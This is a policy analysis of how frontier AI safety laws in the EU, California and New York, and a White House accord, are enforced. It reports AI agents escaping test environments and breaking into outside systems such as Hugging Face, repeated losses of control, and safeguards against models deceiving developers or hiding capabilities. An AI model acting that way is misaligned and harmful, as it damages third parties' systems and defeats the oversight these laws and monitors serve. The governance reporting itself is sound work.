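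The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. In both states, theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

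Suppose a model leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's computers, but nobody is hurt. Neither state seems to require a report unless the model also deceived its developer in this way. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four incidents of this kind, in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission.

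The EU's rules are broader. A serious incident under the AI Act can involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, is five days.

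A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would also drop the condition that someone has to be injured. Its July 2026 text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would treat any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control, as a critical safety incident.

The public will learn little about individual reports. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. California must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. These totals could show how many reports arrive, but not which companies sent them or which failed to send a required report.

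### How a breach reaches the European Commission

Only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so cases do not have to go through the country where the company has its European head office, as GDPR cases do. The Commission can open a case on its own initiative, and the Act gives two groups of outsiders a formal way to bring a case to its attention.

Downstream providers are companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, such as a firm that uses a developer's model to run the customer-service chat for Marta's clothes shop. They can complain to the Commission that the developer has broken the rules, provided they describe the facts and identify the provisions they rely on. They can notice breaches that the public would miss, because Article 53 entitles them to information about the model's capabilities and limits. But they depend on the developer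 for their own product, which may make them reluctant to complain. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to respond and does not require it to open a case.

The other group is the scientific panel, a body of independent experts whom the Commission selects. The panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or belongs in the systemic-risk category although nobody has placed it there. It cannot demand documents from a developer itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. An alert allows the Commission to act but does not require it to.

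A user who thinks a model is dangerous has no equivalent right. They can write to the AI Office, but the letter has no formal status in these proceedings.

Once it takes up a case, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model, which can include its source code. The Commission can also require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market.

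The European Commission can also fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, withholds information or refuses access. The duties began in August 2025, a year before these powers took effect, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

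### Who can act in the two states

Under California's and New York's frontier AI laws, only the attorney general can sue a developer for penalties. Both laws require the state to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. Officials must review reports from developers, but they only "may" review those from the public. A person who reports an incident and hears nothing has no further step to take under either law.

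New York's Act creates no private right of action, but it leaves existing remedies intact, so people can still sue under other laws. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a class action over a hacking incident, brought against OpenAI mainly under California's law on unauthorised computer access. Such suits require a harm that an older law recognises, and a missing safety report or a skipped risk assessment would rarely cause one by itself.

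Employees have stronger rights than the public. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, employees can sue a company that violates their rights and recover their legal fees.

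The New York Act has no whistleblower section, so staff must rely on the state's general employment law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Enforcement and penalties depend on the law, not on the individual duty:

| Law | Who can complain or sue | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Downstream providers can complain; the scientific panel can send alerts | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
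| SB 53 | Anyone can report an incident | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, whistleblower rules | The employee can sue | The courts | Depends on the case |
| California's training-data law | It provides no special route | It names no enforcer | None of its own |
| RAISE Act | Anyone can report an incident | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
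| EU whistleblower directive | The employee can go to court | National authorities and courts | Set by each member state |
| White House Accord | Nobody | Nobody | None |

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of *T*, the European ceiling is the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × *T*. At an illustrative turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. New York's ceiling for *n* violations, in millions of dollars, is

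1 + 3 × (*n* − 1)

Ten violations would cost a developer at most $28 million. If a euro were worth a dollar, it would take about 200 violations to reach the European figure. It is unclear how courts will count violations, so a developer that ignored its framework for a year might have committed one violation or hundreds.

Unlike the other laws, New York's prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. This rule takes effect in January 2027, and the statement must name the company, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. Large developers also pay for the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that supervises them. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

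The fine is trivial for such companies, but the state will have a list of developers that accept that the law covers them. New York City had no such list of employers when it tried to enforce its law on hiring algorithms. The state can also check its list against public information about who has trained large models, which is much easier to find than information about who uses hiring software.

### The White House Accord

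On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The accord commits the companies to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

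The original text contained no dates, but the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. No date has been set for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline without having been audited.

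Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Existing law might apply to some broken promises. SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that falsely claimed to have passed an audit could therefore face a penalty in California, but one that never hired an auditor and did not claim otherwise would not violate that rule. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, although Trump did not include it when he listed agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

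The task force also wants developers to report incidents. Its leaders warned AI companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They plan a reporting system that would cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), a much wider range of events than the two state laws cover. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and it has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

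New York's law could give such a system legal force. It allows the state to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting in place of its own rule, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option but failed to meet the federal standard would be violating New York law. The federal system does not exist yet.

Voluntary federal rules can also be hard to check. In August 2026, the government decided not to publish its voluntary framework for evaluating new models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). The government has other ways to stop a release. In June, it effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, which did not require the company to have broken any safety duty.

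### Has federal law replaced the state laws?

No federal law had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling.

A bipartisan House draft, reported in June, would have set aside state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A federal law could therefore leave developers with either fewer duties or stricter ones. At the end of September, Duball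 described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation.

### What individuals can still do

The AI Act contains two rights for individuals, but neither gives them much influence over frontier developers.

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products on sale. This right is weaker than its GDPR counterpart, because a data protection authority must handle every complaint, while a market surveillance authority only has to take complaints into account in its work. Article 85 is also better suited to complaints about AI systems than about the models behind them, because the Commission supervises the models. If one company makes both the model and the chatbot built on it, the AI Office has a market surveillance authority's powers over the chatbot.

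Article 86 is closer to the GDPR's right of access. Suppose the shop uses an AI system to assess whether customers can pay in instalments, and an employee refuses Marta's application because of its result. The Act classifies assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If the refusal significantly affects Marta and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the shop for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The shop, not the developer of the underlying model, owes her this explanation. The Act's list of fines does not mention Article 86, so any penalty depends on national law.

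The GDPR already gives people related rights over fully automated decisions, and two rulings by the Court of Justice have strengthened them. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after a German credit agency supplied a poor score. The agency argued that it had only calculated a number and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under the agency's argument, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and the agency would not have had to.

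The Court also held in *SCHUFA* that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person objects. The ban is therefore a standing duty, subject to its exceptions. It has a limit like the one in New York City's hiring law. If the shop's staff treat the score as one factor among several, a court may find that they did not draw on it strongly enough for the ban to apply.

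In February 2025 the Court decided what explanation people can demand, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

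Article 86 would fill part of the remaining gap, because it also covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output. But a 2026 EU law, the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards companies need were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
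| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place. It did not explicitly postpone the right in Article 86, but that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk now start in December 2027. Marta would therefore probably struggle to rely on it before then.

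The delay also affects the duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. Without that notice, Marta may not know there is anything to ask about. Until December 2027, she can use the GDPR if software alone rejected her application, or if the shop relied heavily on a score. If an employee really made the decision, with help from an AI system, Marta can still request her data, but she has no clear right to learn what part the system played.

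## How have developers and authorities treated these duties so far?

The largest AI developers have published safety frameworks, but reviewers find them weak, and a watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of not following its own. As of early December 2026, no authority had publicly found a developer in breach of a frontier AI safety duty. American authorities have mostly used older consumer protection and public nuisance laws, while the European Commission is considering its first formal investigations under the AI Act.

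It is too early to read much into the lack of penalties. SB 53 had applied for eleven months, the Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models for four, and the White House Accord was about ten weeks old. New York's law had not taken effect. Under the GDPR, France fined Google €50 million about eight months after the law began to apply, but Ireland took more than three years to produce a draft decision on Facebook.

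| Duty or promise | What is documented | What someone alleges | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | At least five large developers have done so | Reviewers call the content weak | How staff apply the frameworks |
| Follow the framework | OpenAI released a model it rated a high cyber risk | It skipped safeguards its framework required | Whether California looked into this |
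| Publish risk assessments | Some developers publish safety reports with their models | OpenAI left out assessments it had promised | What the full internal assessments contain |
| Report serious incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed some incidents publicly | OpenAI withheld details from California | How many reports authorities have received |
| Protect staff who speak out | OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers | The three say it put its interests before safety | What information they shared, and how |
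| Hire an outside auditor | The deadline is 31 December 2026 | Nothing yet | Whether the audits will have any effect |

### Safety frameworks and their grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

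Missing thresholds matter more now that SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Suppose one company promises to delay a model if the risk becomes "unacceptable", and another promises to delay a model if it succeeds in more than 20% of the company's tests on building weapons. An outsider with the test results could show that the second company had broken its promise, but would struggle to show that the first had.

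The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a two-page summary, reports a panel's grades for nine companies in six areas, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The last column shows the average grade across the nine companies in points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Worst grade | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | D− | 1.6 |
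| Current harms | 9 | B− | F | 1.3 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | F | 1.2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | F | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | F | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | F | 0.4 |

Companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which concerns their plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's. Their record on cookie notices was similar, in that they did the visible part of the job and neglected the rest. But existential safety is also harder than publishing a document, because nobody has a proven method for controlling an AI system more capable than its developers.

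eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall with 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs. They also depend partly on what companies choose to tell the panel, because a company that answers the institute's survey gives the panel more to credit. Five companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025).

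Some frameworks have become less demanding. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. This does not necessarily violate SB 53, which lets developers weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the change. A company could therefore fully comply with its framework while promising less each year, though outsiders can at least compare the published versions.

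### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best baseline for what developers disclosed before SB 53 applied. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main sources of training data or says how much computing power it used. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices, and searched for the information themselves for six of them, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

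The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM and two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78 and raised the overall average. The other ten companies, which include all the best-known developers of frontier models, averaged only about 30.

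The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the decline. The researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In 2024 they also relied entirely on reports from the companies, many of which used the occasion to publish new information. Even so, six companies that appeared in both editions scored lower in the second. Amazon lost only two points, but OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some disclosures also stopped. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest.

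Five of the most important developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) placed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, public rankings can push the worst performers to disclose more but will not produce full openness on their own.

Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models, such as usage policies, and little came from information about how the companies built them. Signing was voluntary, so companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

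The index also shows the limits of the safety information that companies do publish. Developers usually reported many tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can look more capable than it is, so readers cannot tell how far to trust the results.

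### Training data

Training data was one of the subjects companies disclosed least about. The AI Act had required developers to publish a training-data summary for new models since August 2025, so the low scores are not a good sign for compliance. But the index used its own, more detailed questions, so a company could score badly and still have published a summary that satisfies the Act. There seems to be no independent count yet of how many companies have published these summaries, or any independent assessment of how complete they are.

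At the end of December 2025, before California's separate law on training data took effect, xAI asked a federal court to block it. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company argues its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", and that forcing it to disclose them is unconstitutional. Such a lawsuit is not evidence of a breach, and a company that brings one at least admits that the duty might apply to it. This makes its position clearer than that of the New York employers who published nothing and gave no reason.

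### What became of the 2023 promises

Before these laws existed, governments relied on voluntary commitments. In July 2023 the White House announced eight by leading AI companies, including tests by outside experts, protection of model weights and public reports on what their models could and could not do. By July 2024, 16 companies had signed.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. They gave a company one point for an indicator if they found enough evidence and none if they did not, which produced 480 scores.

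The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. This commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies together earned about 8 of 48 possible points, and 11 companies earned none. Some of those 11 hardly develop their own models and have few weights to protect. Others may have good security that they prefer not to describe in public.

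A zero in this study therefore means only that the researchers found no evidence that the company kept the commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it a flaw in the commitments themselves, because the White House had created no way to monitor them.

A company can also score well for keeping its promises but poorly for transparency. OpenAI led this ranking, but in the 2025 transparency index it came second to last among the six companies that had appeared in every edition. The two studies measured different things over different periods, so their results don't conflict, but they are a reason to be careful with any single ranking.

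The companies had agreed to follow the 2023 commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The AI Act and the state laws now cover many of those subjects. The voluntary successor to the commitments is the White House Accord of September 2026. Five of its six signatories, all but xAI, had also signed the 2023 commitments.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and open to public checks. The Accord is more precise than its predecessor, since anyone will be able to see in January whether the six companies have named an auditor. It does little to allow public checks, because the auditors will report to company boards and nothing obliges the companies to publish the auditors' findings.

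### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives both sides.

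The safeguards in question are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The dispute is over when they apply. Let *H* mean that a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, and *L* that it can work on its own for long periods. On the Midas Project's reading, the framework requires the safeguards whenever

*H*

is true. On OpenAI's reading, it requires them only when

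*H* and *L*

are both true. The readings give different answers only for a model that poses a high cyber risk but cannot work alone for long, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex is such a model.

OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have either followed its plan or updated it before the release. His argument is strong because SB 53 makes updating easy.

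Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its position also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. The company said it had no definitive way to measure this and had relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion but does not refute it, because a model can do well on a benchmark without meeting whatever standard OpenAI had in mind.

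The allegation is therefore plausible but unproven. It also shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules that bind them. When a rule is unclear, the company that wrote it is the first to interpret it and has the test results others would need to dispute that interpretation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires little more than that a company choose its own plan, follow it and be honest about it.

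The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced a decision on the complaint since. It may have rejected the complaint, may still be examining it, or may never have opened a case. The Midas Project has no way to find out, whereas a GDPR complainant can take an authority to court if it doesn't respond.

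In September, the group made a second accusation, claiming that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for the danger of losing control of a model, and had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to settle than the February complaint because anyone can check whether a document is on a company's website, though people may again argue about exactly what OpenAI had promised.

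### Incident reports

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and broke into other organisations' computer systems. The public learned of this mainly because the companies announced it, and California's SB 53 played little part in the disclosure. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

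Nobody outside the authorities and the companies knows how many incident reports have arrived. California's first anonymised totals are due in January 2027. The European Commission does not seem to have published a count either.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, suggests how far the state's total might fall short of the actual number of incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state got this figure through an investigation, not from incident reports. SB 53 generally excludes a loss of control that injures nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report any of these incidents, though it probably would have had to report them all under the proposed FRONTIER Act.

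A low total in January will therefore be hard to interpret. It could mean that few serious incidents happened, that companies reported few of them, or that the definition left most of them out.

A developer also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of its agents' most serious attack only when the victim, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, told it days later. Deadlines in SB 53 start when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its tests poorly has fewer incidents to report and can report them later. Victims cannot always tell the developer, because they may not know whose agent broke in.

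### The dismissals at OpenAI

When the law does not require developers to report a problem, the public may depend on employees to reveal it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both the company's account and the researchers'.

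OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

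The accounts are at least partly compatible. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Judging between the accounts would require information that isn't public: what the researchers told METR, what the policy allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did something similar.

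Neither account, as reported, relies on whistleblower law. SB 53 might not have helped the researchers even if they had wanted to use it. It protects reports to certain authorities or people inside the company, so a researcher who told only an outside evaluator such as METR about a serious danger would apparently have no protection. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had also narrowed which employees were eligible. Safety researchers are among the most likely to qualify, so the limit on who can receive a report is probably the bigger obstacle for them.

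The gap could also matter for the White House Accord. An outside auditor learns a good deal from the company's staff, who know which tests went badly. Employees who believe they could lose their jobs over how they talk to an evaluator will say less, whether or not that belief is fair to OpenAI.

### California turns to older law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), it served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, while continuing to monitor whether the AI industry complies with Californian law. The office sued the company on 16 November.

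The complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misleading customers and the public by claiming that it strictly controlled its tests, and failing to follow its own internal policies. These accusations resemble breaches of the duties in SB 53, but the complaint's front page cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

The choice makes sense given what the laws cover. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably interferes with a whole community's health, safety or comfort, and the state does not have to show that it killed 50 people or cost $1 billion. The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or deceptive. Because it covers unlawful practices, a state lawyer can use it to raise breaches of other laws, so the case could still involve SB 53.

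*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the lawsuit seeks money and a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the dangerous practices. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

The state also says that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is true, it matters for every duty that relies on a developer's own records, because a state that struggles to get information about incidents with a subpoena is unlikely to get much more from voluntary reports.

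No court has ruled on the lawsuit's accusations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters the company takes the problem seriously and has cooperated with the attorney general. He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

That reply amounts to a charge of selective enforcement. The charge has some basis, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems and California has not sued Anthropic. But the public record does not show that the two companies' conduct was similar. The complaint describes more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI and a refusal to give details. Nobody has published a comparable count for Anthropic or described how it responded to questions from the state.

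California is still working out how to apply SB 53. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that these choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. An early SB 53 case would help settle questions such as how a court reads an ambiguous framework and how it counts violations. The suit against OpenAI may leave those questions unanswered even if the state wins.

### Other cases under consumer law

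The US Federal Trade Commission has also relied on existing powers. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began that summer. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

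Federal law lets the agency act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry, so it does not need a special AI law to compare what a company told its customers about safety with what the company did. Its case is weaker when the company said nothing or the people harmed were not its customers, although a practice can be unfair without a false statement. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The agency has not accused either company of a specific violation.

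Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and Altman earlier, in June 2026, over a different issue. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing warnings from staff. The case is mainly about harm to users, so it provides little evidence of how states will treat duties concerning catastrophic risk. But it shows that a state without its own frontier AI law can still take a developer to court.

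Older laws have the advantage that courts know them and companies cannot write their own exceptions. But they usually apply after something has gone wrong or a company has said something misleading, so they would be hard to use against a developer that quietly skipped a risk assessment and, by luck, caused no harm.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026, about two months after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act against them. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the requests as an investigation. But in early December a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

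On 4 December Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. The Commission had asked for more detail on the incidents and on whether they affected any organisations in the EU. This suggests that it did not yet have a full account from the companies, either because the rules had not required one or because they had left things out.

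The AI Act may not cover the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers argued the Act does not apply because the agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. Legislators included this exemption so that the law would not burden researchers whose work never reaches the public.

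The text of the Act also supports the opposite view. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before a model's release were exempt. The people who spoke to Bloomberg made the related point that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

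The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents attacked real organisations, but the companies had meant the tests to stay inside a closed environment, and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether an accident can turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. Timing may also be a problem, because the attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's powers to impose fines began.

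If courts accept the exemption, the Commission could still review how the companies assess the models they already sell, but it would have little power over the tests in which the known incidents occurred. The main check on unreleased models would be the confidential summaries of internal risks that developers must send to California and, from 2027, New York.

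## Which features predict whether an AI safety duty will be honoured?

Companies are most likely to meet a duty when outsiders can see a breach and someone other than the company decides what counts as compliance. AI developers will therefore probably keep publishing safety frameworks, because a missing one is obvious. Authorities will probably enforce the duty to follow those frameworks only when a failure becomes public. Few employees are likely to use their new whistleblower rights. These forecasts rest mostly on experience with privacy law, and they could be wrong because AI law differs from it.

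### Eight features and the evidence for them

The record of the GDPR and its comparison cases points to eight features that help a duty take hold.

| Feature | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Nobody has to request anything | By 2019, 18% of Europeans had used the right of access, while 62% of popular EU websites showed a cookie notice soon after the GDPR began to apply |
| It binds a few identifiable companies | Nobody could tell which New York employers had to publish a bias audit |
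| Outsiders can see a breach | Websites showed cookie notices, but about two-thirds of those that offered a refusal probably ignored it |
| The company neither sets the standard nor applies it to itself | New York employers decided privately that the hiring law did not cover them |
| Someone has a stake and legal standing | noyb traces almost 40% of GDPR fines by value up to 2023 to its own litigation |
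| The enforcer has staff and jurisdiction | New York City's department had no AI expertise and got no new resources for the hiring law |
| The penalty matters | At a 1% chance of a penalty, silence cost a New York employer about $5,500 a year at most |
| Compliance also serves the company | New phone operators transfer numbers quickly because they gain a customer |

Visibility is the best-supported predictor, because the two cookie duties differ in little else. Most of the other comparisons involve more differences. For example, moving a phone number differs from moving a purchase history in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the new operator's interest in the transfer.

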